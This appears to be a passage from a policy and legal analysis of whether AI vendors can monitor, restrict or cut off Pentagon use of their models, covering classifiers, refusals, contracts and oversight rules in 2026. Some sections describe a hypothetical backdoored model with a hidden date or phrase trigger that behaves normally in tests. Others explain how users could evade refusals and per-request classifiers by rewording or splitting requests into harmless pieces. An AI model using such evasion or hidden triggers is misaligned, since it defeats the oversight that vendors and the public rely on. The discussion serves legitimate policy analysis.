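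OpenAI's control over the safeguards is a better reason to think that it can cut off service. Suppose that every request to the model must first pass through an OpenAI classifier, and that OpenAI can update this classifier at any time. OpenAI could then set the classifier to reject all requests from the unit building files on citizens, or from everyone. This would cut off service even if another company owned the servers.

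Several details would decide whether this is possible, and OpenAI has not published them:

- Whether the classifiers can block a request, or only flag it for somebody to look at later. OpenAI says they will help it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which flagging alone would do.
- Whether the Pentagon must test and approve each update. If it must, as with new versions of Claude Gov, it could refuse an update designed to cut off one of its own units.
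- What happens if OpenAI's staff withdraw. The system could stop when the classifiers stop, or a cloud operator might be able to bypass them and keep the model running.
- Who employs the people with access to the classified servers. A cleared OpenAI engineer may be able to read a screen but have no authority to change anything on it.

OpenAI probably has more technical control than Anthropic had, because it says it runs and updates software alongside the deployed model, whereas Anthropic's officials testified that they could not do this. But the evidence for OpenAI's control is much weaker, because it comes from a company announcement written to defend a controversial deal and nobody has tested it in court. In discussing what happens if the government breaks the terms, OpenAI mentions ending the contract but not switching off the model.

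The Pentagon's reasons for agreeing are unclear. In the same week that Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic, partly because it could supposedly interfere with a running model, his department signed with OpenAI, which advertised continuing control over its safeguards. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to abuse that control. It may also have kept the right to approve changes, in which case OpenAI has less control than its announcement implies.

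### Withholding the next version

A vendor with no access to the running model can still withhold future models. Each version of Claude Gov completely replaces the last, so Anthropic can apply pressure by not delivering the next one. It can do this without access to the classified network or help from Palantir.

A vendor could also train the next version to refuse the misuse. The Pentagon's testers give new models realistic tasks, so they would probably notice if one refused to build the files. They could then ask Anthropic to change it, or reject it and keep the old version. But they might accept the refusals if the new model was much better at everything else. Releasing a new model therefore lets a vendor combine a restriction with an improvement, which is harder to do with a model the customer already has.

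A vendor could in principle secretly train a model to behave normally in tests but stop working after a certain date or when it encountered a particular phrase. Testers might miss this because they can only try the prompts they think of. The government's lawyers fell back on the risk of such future tampering, and the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But a hidden trigger can't deter a customer that doesn't know about it, and if the vendor announced the trigger, no armed force would install the model. An expiry date that both sides openly agreed in the contract could work, and it would let the vendor decide at regular intervals whether to continue.

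The harm from withholding new models depends on how quickly the customer's old model loses value. A model that could summarise a thousand intercepted messages in March can still do so in December, but it loses value relative to the newest models, which rivals, enemies and other government agencies may be using.

The evidence on speed is rough. Axios quoted a remark at the May appeal hearing that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today". This was rhetoric, but it fits with Hegseth's order that new models should reach his forces within 30 days of public release. Anthropic's next major release, Mythos, is better evidence. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the break, Anthropic announced that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work. The district court cited news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, which is part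 of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The White House's budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use it too. Within two months of the break, at least one part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk apparently wanted a model that Claude Gov's existing users did not have.

A simple calculation compares withholding new versions with a sudden cutoff. Suppose the old model's value, as a share of the newest version's, halves every h months, so that after t months the unit has 2^(−t/h) of what it could have had. The last column of this table shows the total shortfall over six months as a fraction of the loss from having no model at all for that time, assuming the unit finds no replacement.

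| Time for value to halve | Value left after 3 months | Value left after 6 months | Loss over 6 months, compared with a sudden cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 28% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 15% |

If a vendor withholds newer models, it seems plausible that the customer's existing model would lose half its value every three to six months for work at the limit of what models can do, such as finding flaws in software before an attacker does. For sorting and summarising documents, even a halving every twelve months may be too fast an estimate. A unit that builds files on citizens mostly needs a model that can read many records and connect them, which existing models already do well. Withholding newer models is therefore probably weakest against this use, which is one of the two that Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

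In the earlier example, the unit gained 2 from misuse and lost 20 in a cutoff. If the 20 represents six months without the model, the unit would lose about 9.2 from withholding when the model's value halves every three months, and about 5.6 when it halves every six. Suppose the vendor is 90% likely to act on misuse it detects, and the other numbers stay the same. Misuse then has a 26% chance of leading to withholding, so the unit's expected loss is 2.4 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The threat deters the unit only in the first case, where the expected loss is more than the 2 it gains from misuse.

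Withholding updates is also hard to target. A single version of the model may serve a whole network, so all its users would fall behind because of one unit's conduct. The vendor would have to withhold updates for months, while officials could see the newer commercial version everyone else was using.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could have withheld its Mythos model from the government, which it was suing over its blacklisting, but it did not. It briefed senior officials about Mythos before making it available outside the company and later gave government partners access. Anthropic says it also committed "substantial resources", free of charge to national security customers, to help secure critical software. It had good commercial and public-spirited reasons to cooperate, but a customer estimating whether Anthropic would withhold a model as punishment would notice that it had not done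 so during this dispute.

### Refusals as the smallest cutoff

A model's trained refusals are built into its weights, so they work even on a closed network with no connection to the vendor, unless somebody retrains the model or finds a way around them. Anthropic could not close an account or update a filter for Claude Gov, so trained refusals were the only form of cutoff that could operate during a mission. Anthropic would have had to choose them months earlier, without knowing what the mission was.

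In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Katsas described two types of training behind Claude's refusals. One disables specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The other teaches Claude to follow a "constitution" of general principles, including respect for individual privacy and political freedom. A model with this training might refuse to build files on thousands of citizens even though nobody trained it specifically on the surveillance red line. It might also refuse lawful work that looks similar, because a general principle of respecting privacy covers foreign intelligence targets as well as Americans.

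Anthropic told the appeals court that Amodei knew of no case in which its usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation, while the court held that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. These statements are easier to reconcile because the usage restrictions are only contract terms and the refusals come from training. At least some of the refusals that came up in the lawsuits involved the commercial model, which may refuse to work with classified material. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better.

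A model's refusals are a poor substitute for the ability to shut off access. A determined unit can reword a request or divide it into harmless-looking pieces, asking for a person's travel history in one prompt and a list of that person's friends in another. Each refusal also delays the unit by only a few seconds before it can try again.

A refusal rate that an office worker would barely notice can cause serious trouble for a military customer whose model works through long tasks by itself. If the model refuses 1% of steps, and each refusal is independent, it will finish a 100-step task without a refusal only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At a rate of 0.1%, it will do so 90% of the time. Real refusals cluster around sensitive subjects, so a logistics office may rarely see one while a targeting cell sees them every day.

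The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The phrase appeared in a version of the contract that would have expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. That version defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have such rates, and listed testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables. In a separate document dated 6 February, OpenAI and the government had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

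OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document was apparently an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and later said that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

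There is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted the wording, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft, but government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

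It is also unclear what "minimal" would have meant, because the definition gave no number and did not say which requests the model should accept. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably referred to a model with few safeguards or none. More innocently, the Pentagon may have wanted a model like Anthropic's existing Claude Gov, which doesn't refuse to process a document because it is marked secret or describes a weapon. OpenAI says it is not supplying models with their guardrails off, which fits the second reading. But if OpenAI did train most refusals out of its military models, it would depend on its classifiers to stop forbidden requests, and those work only as long as OpenAI controls them.

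## What the contracts let a vendor do

A vendor that can shut off a model may still have no right to do so. If the contract requires the vendor to keep supplying the service, a cutoff breaches it and the customer can claim for its losses. Contracts mattered even more to Anthropic because it could not shut off its model on the classified networks itself and could only have tried to make Palantir do it.

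### Who has promised what to whom

A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. On the classified networks, the Pentagon had a contract with Palantir, and Palantir had one with Anthropic. Palantir promised Anthropic that it would respect the usage policy. If the military unit in the opening example builds its files, Anthropic can complain to Palantir, but the unit and its commanders have promised Anthropic nothing. Under federal contract law, a subcontractor generally can't bring its own claim against the government and has to persuade the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf.

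Palantir may have put the same restrictions in its contract with the Pentagon, in which case Palantir could enforce them. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform used for targeting, and licenses it to the US military. The platform's tools include models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Palantir would be reluctant to enforce the restrictions, because it would be risking its relationship with its customer to defend the rules of a company that supplies one component.

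A model developer may have strong leverage over the prime contractor itself. The law firm Baker Botts described contractors that cannot negotiate their click-through agreements with model providers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, similarly argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies building on somebody else's model lack the leverage to make its developer comply with government demands. The association wanted lighter duties for its members, and Palantir can probably bargain harder than most of them. But a developer that can end its agreement with the prime contractor has at least an indirect way to cut off the military.

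Anthropic also had its direct agreement of July 2025. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists it as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. According to thezvi, it covered classified networks, but The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described classified deployment as the subject of the follow-up deal that Anthropic refused to sign. The Intercept had seen contract documents, and its account fits better with Anthropic's own complaint. If The Intercept is right, the direct agreement covered prototype work, and Anthropic had only Palantir's promise for the classified work.

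### What the vendors' terms say

Anthropic's usage policy, even with the exceptions it granted to government customers, forbids certain uses even if they are legal. This makes a breach relatively simple to establish, because Anthropic only has to show that the unit did something the policy forbids. The agreement that the policy belongs to determines what Anthropic may do next. The wording of Anthropic's direct agreement wasn't public when thezvi wrote about it in March. He was confident that it contained the red lines, but couldn't tell how much of Anthropic's protection came from the contract and how much from a good working relationship and the freedom to leave.

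OpenAI has published more. The clauses it released on 28 February let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and then list exceptions, most of which depend on rules that already exist:

- The models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, and the Pentagon writes its own policy.
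- The Pentagon will not use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives that the contract cites.
- It will not use them for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (an 1878 law restricting the use of troops as police) and other laws permit.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later changes them. Almost every legal opinion thezvi had seen rejected this, though he thought there was a case for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons systems, while the sentence about human control refers only to undated "Department policy". The difference may soon matter, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered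 the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

When OpenAI added its wording on surveillance on 2 March, it also reported the Pentagon's assurance about the NSA and similar agencies. The Intercept pointed out that OpenAI had not released the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether the assurance was binding. If the assurance isn't in the contract, OpenAI could not treat use by the NSA as a breach of contract.

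OpenAI's full public position on a cutoff is that it "could terminate" the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". OpenAI does not specify a notice period, who decides whether a violation has happened, or whether it may suspend service while it investigates.

Less is known about Google's agreement. News of the classified deal came out in the last days of April (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). Google very probably accepted "any lawful use" language, given Hegseth's January order. How much right it has to object to anything depends on whether it obtained exceptions like OpenAI's.

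In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI engineers work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

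The Intercept's article describes no termination, suspension or notice clauses in any of the four sets of documents. Such clauses almost certainly exist, since a government contract without them would be very strange, and they may have been redacted. For now, the best public evidence that any of these vendors is allowed to end a military contract over misuse seems to be one answer in OpenAI's FAQ.

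### What an "all lawful uses" clause changes

Suppose a vendor can prove that a military unit is building files on Americans from purchased records. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the unit is in breach if this amounts to mass surveillance. Under an "all lawful uses" clause with no further limits, the unit is in breach only if it broke the law. Much of this activity is currently legal, as Amodei complained, so the vendor could have proof of it and still have no grounds for ending the contract.

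Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor is 80% sure of the facts. If it is also 90% sure that those facts fall under the policy's ban, it can be 72% confident of a breach. If it instead has to show that the use was illegal, and gives itself a 25% chance of persuading a court, its confidence drops to 20%. Better monitoring would make the vendor surer of the facts, but not of whether those facts amount to a breach.

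A narrower promise, such as OpenAI's wording on surveillance, can restore some of what the general clause takes away. But while the contract is running, the government usually interprets that promise. Pentagon lawyers know the orders, targets and secret legal opinions, and the vendor typically knows none of these. A court could eventually disagree with the Pentagon, but secret programmes seldom reach court.

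OpenAI's position is unclear. thezvi reported that Altman said it was not up to OpenAI to interpret the law, but also that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. thezvi could not see how to reconcile the two statements. Perhaps OpenAI means to defer on close questions and refuse only flagrant abuses, in which case it would have a right to stop but rarely use it.

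In negotiations with Anthropic, Emil Michael proposed a clause in which the Pentagon promised to keep human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a way out of the promise. They would let the Pentagon, rather than the vendor, decide whether a weapon needs an override. The Pentagon might have a good reason to leave one out, such as the risk that an enemy would take control of it. Once the Pentagon had decided that an override was not appropriate, leaving it out would not be a breach unless the vendor could show that the decision was unreasonable or made in bad faith.

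An "all lawful uses" clause may also limit what a vendor's filters can block. According to thezvi, both sides cared so much about the wording because they believed such a clause would bar a vendor from deliberately building safeguards that refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. Under this theory, the vendor could block a use, or in an extreme case end the agreement after a wind-down, only if the contract specifically forbade that use. He did not vouch for the theory, and OpenAI seems to reject it, since it plans to rely on its safety stack. If the theory is correct, the safety stack gives OpenAI much less control than its announcement suggests, because OpenAI could use it only to block uses its contract already bans.

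### Whether analysing purchased data is "surveillance"

OpenAI's additional wording of 2 March says that, consistent with laws including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the company's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It adds that "the Department understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

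Suppose the unit buys a month of phone location records for all of Tulsa, Oklahoma, from a data broker and asks the model to list everyone who went to a particular mosque and later travelled to New York. Most people would call this surveillance. Brad Carson, a former congressman and former general counsel of the Army, described in comments that thezvi reproduced how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could argue that it isn't.

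The lawyer starts with FISA, the 1978 law that governs wiretaps for intelligence purposes. Carson says FISA defines surveillance as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. The lawyer applies that definition because the contract cites FISA. The unit intercepted nothing and only bought records that phone apps had already collected. Carson says intelligence agencies already regard such work as analysis of commercial data, not surveillance.

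"Tracking" and "monitoring" give the lawyer more trouble because, as far as Carson recalls, neither has a special legal meaning. The lawyer argues that both involve watching over time, and that tracking also requires a particular person to track, so a single search of stored records is neither. On this argument, the unit could run a new search every Monday and treat each one as separate. Finally, the lawyer argues that "the Department understands" is an odd way to write a prohibition and must be weaker than a plain one.

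The first step has a good answer. If surveillance means only interception, the reference to commercially acquired information would have almost no effect, because buying records from a broker doesn't intercept anything. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. FISA also defines the longer phrase "electronic surveillance", whereas the contract uses "surveillance" alone, which has a broader everyday meaning. The second sentence opens with "For the avoidance of doubt", so its purpose is to settle what the first one covers. The phrase "the Department understands" could also help OpenAI, because the Pentagon would look foolish in court arguing against an understanding it had put in writing.

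OpenAI's reading therefore seems better on purchased data in general. Carson himself thought the new language, if carried out in good faith, would restrict intelligence agencies more than current law does. The lawyer's point about single searches is harder to dismiss. Weekly searches for the same people look like monitoring whatever the lawyer calls them, but the clause doesn't say how long the unit must watch someone before that counts as monitoring. One search across a whole city might escape the ban on tracking and monitoring, though it exposes far more people than following a single suspect for a month.

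OpenAI might well win this argument. But if it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it also has to accept a 30% chance that cutting off the unit would breach the contract.

### Whether a vendor may stop work during a dispute

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. Its standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until any dispute is finally resolved. This is meant to prevent, for example, an ammunition supplier from halting deliveries to an army over an unpaid invoice.

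A vendor that suspected the unit would have to follow these steps:

1. It submits a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract.
2. The officer decides. For a large claim for money, the officer has 60 days to answer or to set a date for answering.
3. If the vendor loses, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

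An appeal may take years, and the vendor has to keep the model running throughout. If the vendor wins, the board or court can award money or rule on what the contract means, but generally can't order the unit to stop or to delete its files. The government can usually end the contract whenever it likes by paying for the work done and certain costs, but the vendor has no equivalent right.

A vendor can sometimes stop work if the government has committed a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat much of the contract's purpose. Typically, the government has failed to pay. A vendor could argue that its red lines were so central to the contract that violating them was equally serious, which is plausible where both sides spent months negotiating them. But it would have to stop work before knowing whether a judge agrees. If the judge disagrees, the vendor has abandoned the contract,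 and the government can terminate for default and charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

Suppose a vendor cuts off service with a year left on a contract worth $2 million a month, and a replacement costs $3 million a month. If the cutoff breached the contract, the vendor would owe the difference, $12 million. If the chance of a breach was 30%, the expected cost would be $3.6 million. A large AI company can afford this. A default on its record would probably hurt it more, because agencies consider past performance when they choose suppliers.

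Commercial software terms usually let the supplier suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but these rights may not apply under a government contract. In 2018 the General Services Administration (GSA) adopted a rule for commercial supplier agreements that bars a supplier from suspending or ending the government's rights on its own initiative unless the federal contract allows it. A supplier that believes the agency is in breach must bring a claim and keep performing. OpenAI's phrase "as with any contract" is therefore wrong for contracts under this rule.

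OpenAI's agreement may be different. The journalist Jack Poulson pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's "frontier AI" awards are other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The standard disputes clause does not apply to them automatically, so the parties can negotiate their own. A vendor with enough bargaining power could obtain a right to suspend service to one unit on reasonable suspicion, or to leave after 60 days' notice. The Pentagon could equally insist that the vendor continue providing service.

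| Vendor's position | Whom it can hold to its terms | Whether it must keep working during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a prime contractor | The prime contractor | Depends on their agreement, which may copy the prime contractor's own duty |
| Has a direct prototype agreement | The Pentagon | Depends on what the two sides negotiated |
| Has an ordinary procurement contract | The Pentagon | Yes, unless the government's breach is serious enough to excuse it |

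If Anthropic withdrew Claude from Palantir's product, Palantir would have to replace it quickly or break its contract with the Pentagon. Palantir could try to recover its losses from Anthropic unless their agreement allowed the withdrawal.

Slower kinds of cutoff can also cause legal trouble. The Intercept reported that all four companies agreed, under the 2025 prototype agreements, to provide access to their best large language models. A vendor that withheld its newest model to punish a unit might break that promise, depending on the wording. The vendor's safest course is to let the contract expire, but the government could still try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act.

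### Clauses and rules proposed in 2026

In 2026, the US government began to write rules aimed more specifically at AI vendors that might withhold service. Israel had tried something similar with its suppliers in the Nimbus cloud contract. In March, GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and overridden any conflicting terms of the contractor or the model's developer.

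The draft also said that a system must not refuse requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not require the vendor to retrain the model. Apparently, a vendor could have kept refusals already trained into the model but would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy. The government could suspend its use of a system over performance problems, but the vendor had no matching right. Before retiring a model, the vendor had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old model and its successor together for 30 days.

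After complaints from industry, GSA published a much milder version in June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the licence now covers only the purposes and scope of work in the contract. A vendor would also get written notice and a chance to fix any breach of the clause's rules on political bias before it had to pay decommissioning costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

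The licence is still irrevocable, however. If the unit used the model for something outside the scope of work, the vendor could object that the use was unlicensed, but it could not withdraw the licence. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the clause's duties would also extend beyond the prime contractor to developers and operators who may not have signed the main contract. The clause was still a proposal when public comments closed on 3 August. It would apply to purchases through GSA, but not automatically to the Pentagon's own prototype agreements.

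The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes much further. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their missions depend. Removing a vendor's right to suspend service would not satisfy this requirement if the vendor were still technically able to shut the system off. Holding the weights on government computers would be one of the "other means".

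The memorandum instructs agencies and does not change any contract by itself. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. If they do, OpenAI's arrangement may conflict with those requirements, because classifiers that can block requests would give OpenAI the kind of capability the memorandum tells agencies to eliminate.

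The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations took this to cover companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, though the text doesn't say so expressly. The policies also forbid unlawful surveillance, so a vendor that stopped service over a clearly illegal programme could claim to be following them. But a vendor that cut off two units over lawful uses of purchased data would risk losing all its national security contracts. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The order also covers subcontractors, so supplying the military through Palantir would not protect Anthropic.

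## What a vendor can see of military use

A vendor can't use its right to end a contract over misuse unless it learns of the misuse. Companies that sell AI models to the public usually detect misuse by using software to screen what customers type, and staff sometimes read it too. On a classified network, the vendor may have no access to this text. Even with access, the vendor often can't tell from the text whether a request breaks the rules.

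### From a request to a violation

An analyst could type the same prompt for very different purposes. One who uploads a spreadsheet and types, "Match these 4,000 names to phone numbers and home addresses, and group the people who share either," may be mapping a militant network abroad so that soldiers can capture its members, which neither of Anthropic's red lines forbids. Or the spreadsheet may list people who attended a protest in Ohio, and the analyst may be building the files that the usage policy prohibits.

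The vendor may not see this request. If it does, it may not know which operation the request serves. Opening the spreadsheet would help, but a list of 4,000 American names wouldn't identify the operation, because the military also has to locate Americans when it evacuates them from a war zone. Even if the vendor knows the operation, it may not know the legal authority or the intelligence behind it. For example, if the unit is tracing forty people in Ohio, a court may have secretly approved the tracing based on evidence that they work for a foreign government.

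To enforce its own usage policy, Anthropic mainly needs to know who the people are and how many there are. A vendor with an "all lawful uses" clause needs to know the legal authority, which the government rarely shares with a software supplier.

The source of the data can also matter. Late in the negotiations, according to thezvi, Anthropic became willing to allow work under FISA, the wiretapping law, so long as Claude would not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. But a column of phone numbers looks the same whether it came from a wiretap or a data broker. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* described an internal memo, leaked in March, in which Amodei made this point, writing that a model lacks information on whether its data concerns Americans or foreigners and whether a human is in the loop. He later apologised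 for the memo, Fortune (2026) reported, but he was right about this.

Even a vendor that read every request could miss some surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI searching all the messages in a large database and giving each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which it argues is currently legal. A unit could do this through millions of separate requests, each containing one message and an instruction to rate its tone from 1 to 10. A classifier that checks requests one at a time would find nothing wrong. To recognise the surveillance, the vendor would have to know how many messages the unit was scoring, whose they were, and what it did with the scores.

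### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov's monitor doesn't change this, because it records only risk scores, which Anthropic can't read.

The court's account doesn't specify who can read the scores. If the cloud provider, Palantir or the Pentagon keeps them, that organisation has a list of suspicious requests and a reason not to send it to Anthropic.

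thezvi gave a very different description in early March. He wrote that Claude Gov had external classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic had engineers working with the customer who "were able to monitor queries". If so, Anthropic could see a good deal.

The court record deserves more weight than thezvi's account. As with the supposed kill switch, the government was well placed to disprove Anthropic's sworn account and did not dispute it. thezvi wrote within days of the break, relied partly on private sources, and warned that they could be wrong. The court record is still limited, because a judge who calls a fact undisputed has not investigated it.

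Both accounts may be partly true. In the introduction to its appeal brief, Anthropic says it has "no visibility" into how the Pentagon uses a deployed Claude. Later in the brief, it makes a narrower claim, that it lacks "direct visibility" into models that support military operations through a partner's platform. An engineer who helps set up such a system will see test prompts, and users may show the engineer requests that went wrong. thezvi may have been referring to this kind of access, or to prototype work outside the classified networks.

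Anthropic therefore probably learned about military use from support calls and complaints, as any supplier would. These are a poor way to discover misuse, because a customer will report a refusal that gets in its way, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention evidently did, but a unit building forbidden files has no reason to call if the model is working well.

### Whether OpenAI can "independently verify" its red lines

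OpenAI says its deployment, with its own classifiers and security-cleared staff, will "enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI announced it. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described the technical safeguards as systems that OpenAI "plans to build". A few days later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said their terms were "still being negotiated", and the two sides had set aside three months to work out the details. Axios's *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) had earlier cited a source who said OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how customers used its technology, and the freedom to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use.

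If OpenAI got everything it wanted, its classifiers would screen the requests, and its staff could learn which ones the classifiers had flagged. It would depend on the cleared staff to find out what those requests were for.

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the government must also decide that the person has a "need to know" the particular information. The most sensitive programmes also keep their own access lists. A cleared OpenAI engineer who is fixing a logistics tool therefore has no right to see an intelligence unit's work.

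Engineers would still learn a lot about the systems they helped build, including which databases feed the model, what standing instructions it gets, and roughly how many requests it handles. An engineer who connects the model to a broker's records of American phone locations learns more than a classifier could infer from the prompts. But a unit that wants to hide this from the vendor can connect the data itself or ask a contractor to do it.

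"Independently" overstates OpenAI's ability to check the Pentagon's conduct, because OpenAI would rely on access that the Pentagon grants, and the Pentagon could deny access to the programmes most likely to cross a red line.

If the engineer does see the files, it is a crime to disclose classified information from them to anyone who isn't authorised to have it, such as a journalist or a manager in San Francisco who isn't cleared for the programme. The engineer can talk to cleared colleagues with a need to know, to the responsible Pentagon officials, or to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. A 1998 law lets employees of intelligence contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the complaint goes to the intelligence committees in Congress.

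That law is meant for things like illegality and serious abuse, so the engineer's complaint may not qualify if the unit's use of purchased data is legal but breaks the promise to OpenAI. The inspector general also has no duty to tell OpenAI what the investigation found.

OpenAI's executives might be able to hear the engineer's report. The Pentagon's security rules require a contractor with a facility clearance to have its senior management official cleared too, so normally at least one top executive can receive secrets. But the government would also have to admit that executive to the particular programme, and most of the board would probably have no clearance. The engineer could try telling the board only, "I recommend that we suspend this account," but even this might disclose something secret if it showed that the account belonged to a hidden programme. The directors would then have to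 risk government retaliation on a recommendation that nobody could explain to them.

Altman has claimed that he would "pull the plug" if the Pentagon went too far, according to thezvi. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how he would learn of a suspected breach. The company could partly fix this by agreeing with the Pentagon in advance on an executive and an outside lawyer with security clearances, and on an official who must answer their questions by a deadline. OpenAI expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI companies and cloud providers, but that would be an awkward place to accuse a military unit of misconduct because OpenAI's competitors would be present.

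### How often a flag would be right

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent requests if misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is misuse, and that the classifier catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are misuse, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. The chance that a flagged request is misuse is then

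95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a cleared reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

These error rates are fairly close to what vendors have measured. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick Claude into helping with dangerous weapons, chiefly chemical ones. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The next table applies these rates to the same 10 million requests. It assumes a 95% catch rate for the 2026 version, and its last row assumes that the unit disguises its requests well.

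| Classifier | Misuse caught | Harmless requests flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's 2025 rates | 95.6% | 0.38% | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's 2026 rate for harmless requests | 95% | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Disguised misuse | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A surveillance classifier would probably do worse than any of these. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a filter can recognise them from the text, whereas a list of names and addresses is forbidden only in certain circumstances. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its military classifiers, and measuring them would be difficult. Testers would need to run about 3,000 harmless requests without a false flag to be 95% confident that a classifier's false-flag rate is at most 0.1%. Those requests would also have to resemble secret work.

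Several flags from the same unit can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a unit's requests all belong to one project, so either all are misuse or none are. Suppose also that the classifier's mistakes are random. Each flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by 950, the 95% detection rate divided by the 0.1% false-positive rate. The probability of misuse is 0.9% after one flag, 90% after two in a row, and over 99.9% after three.

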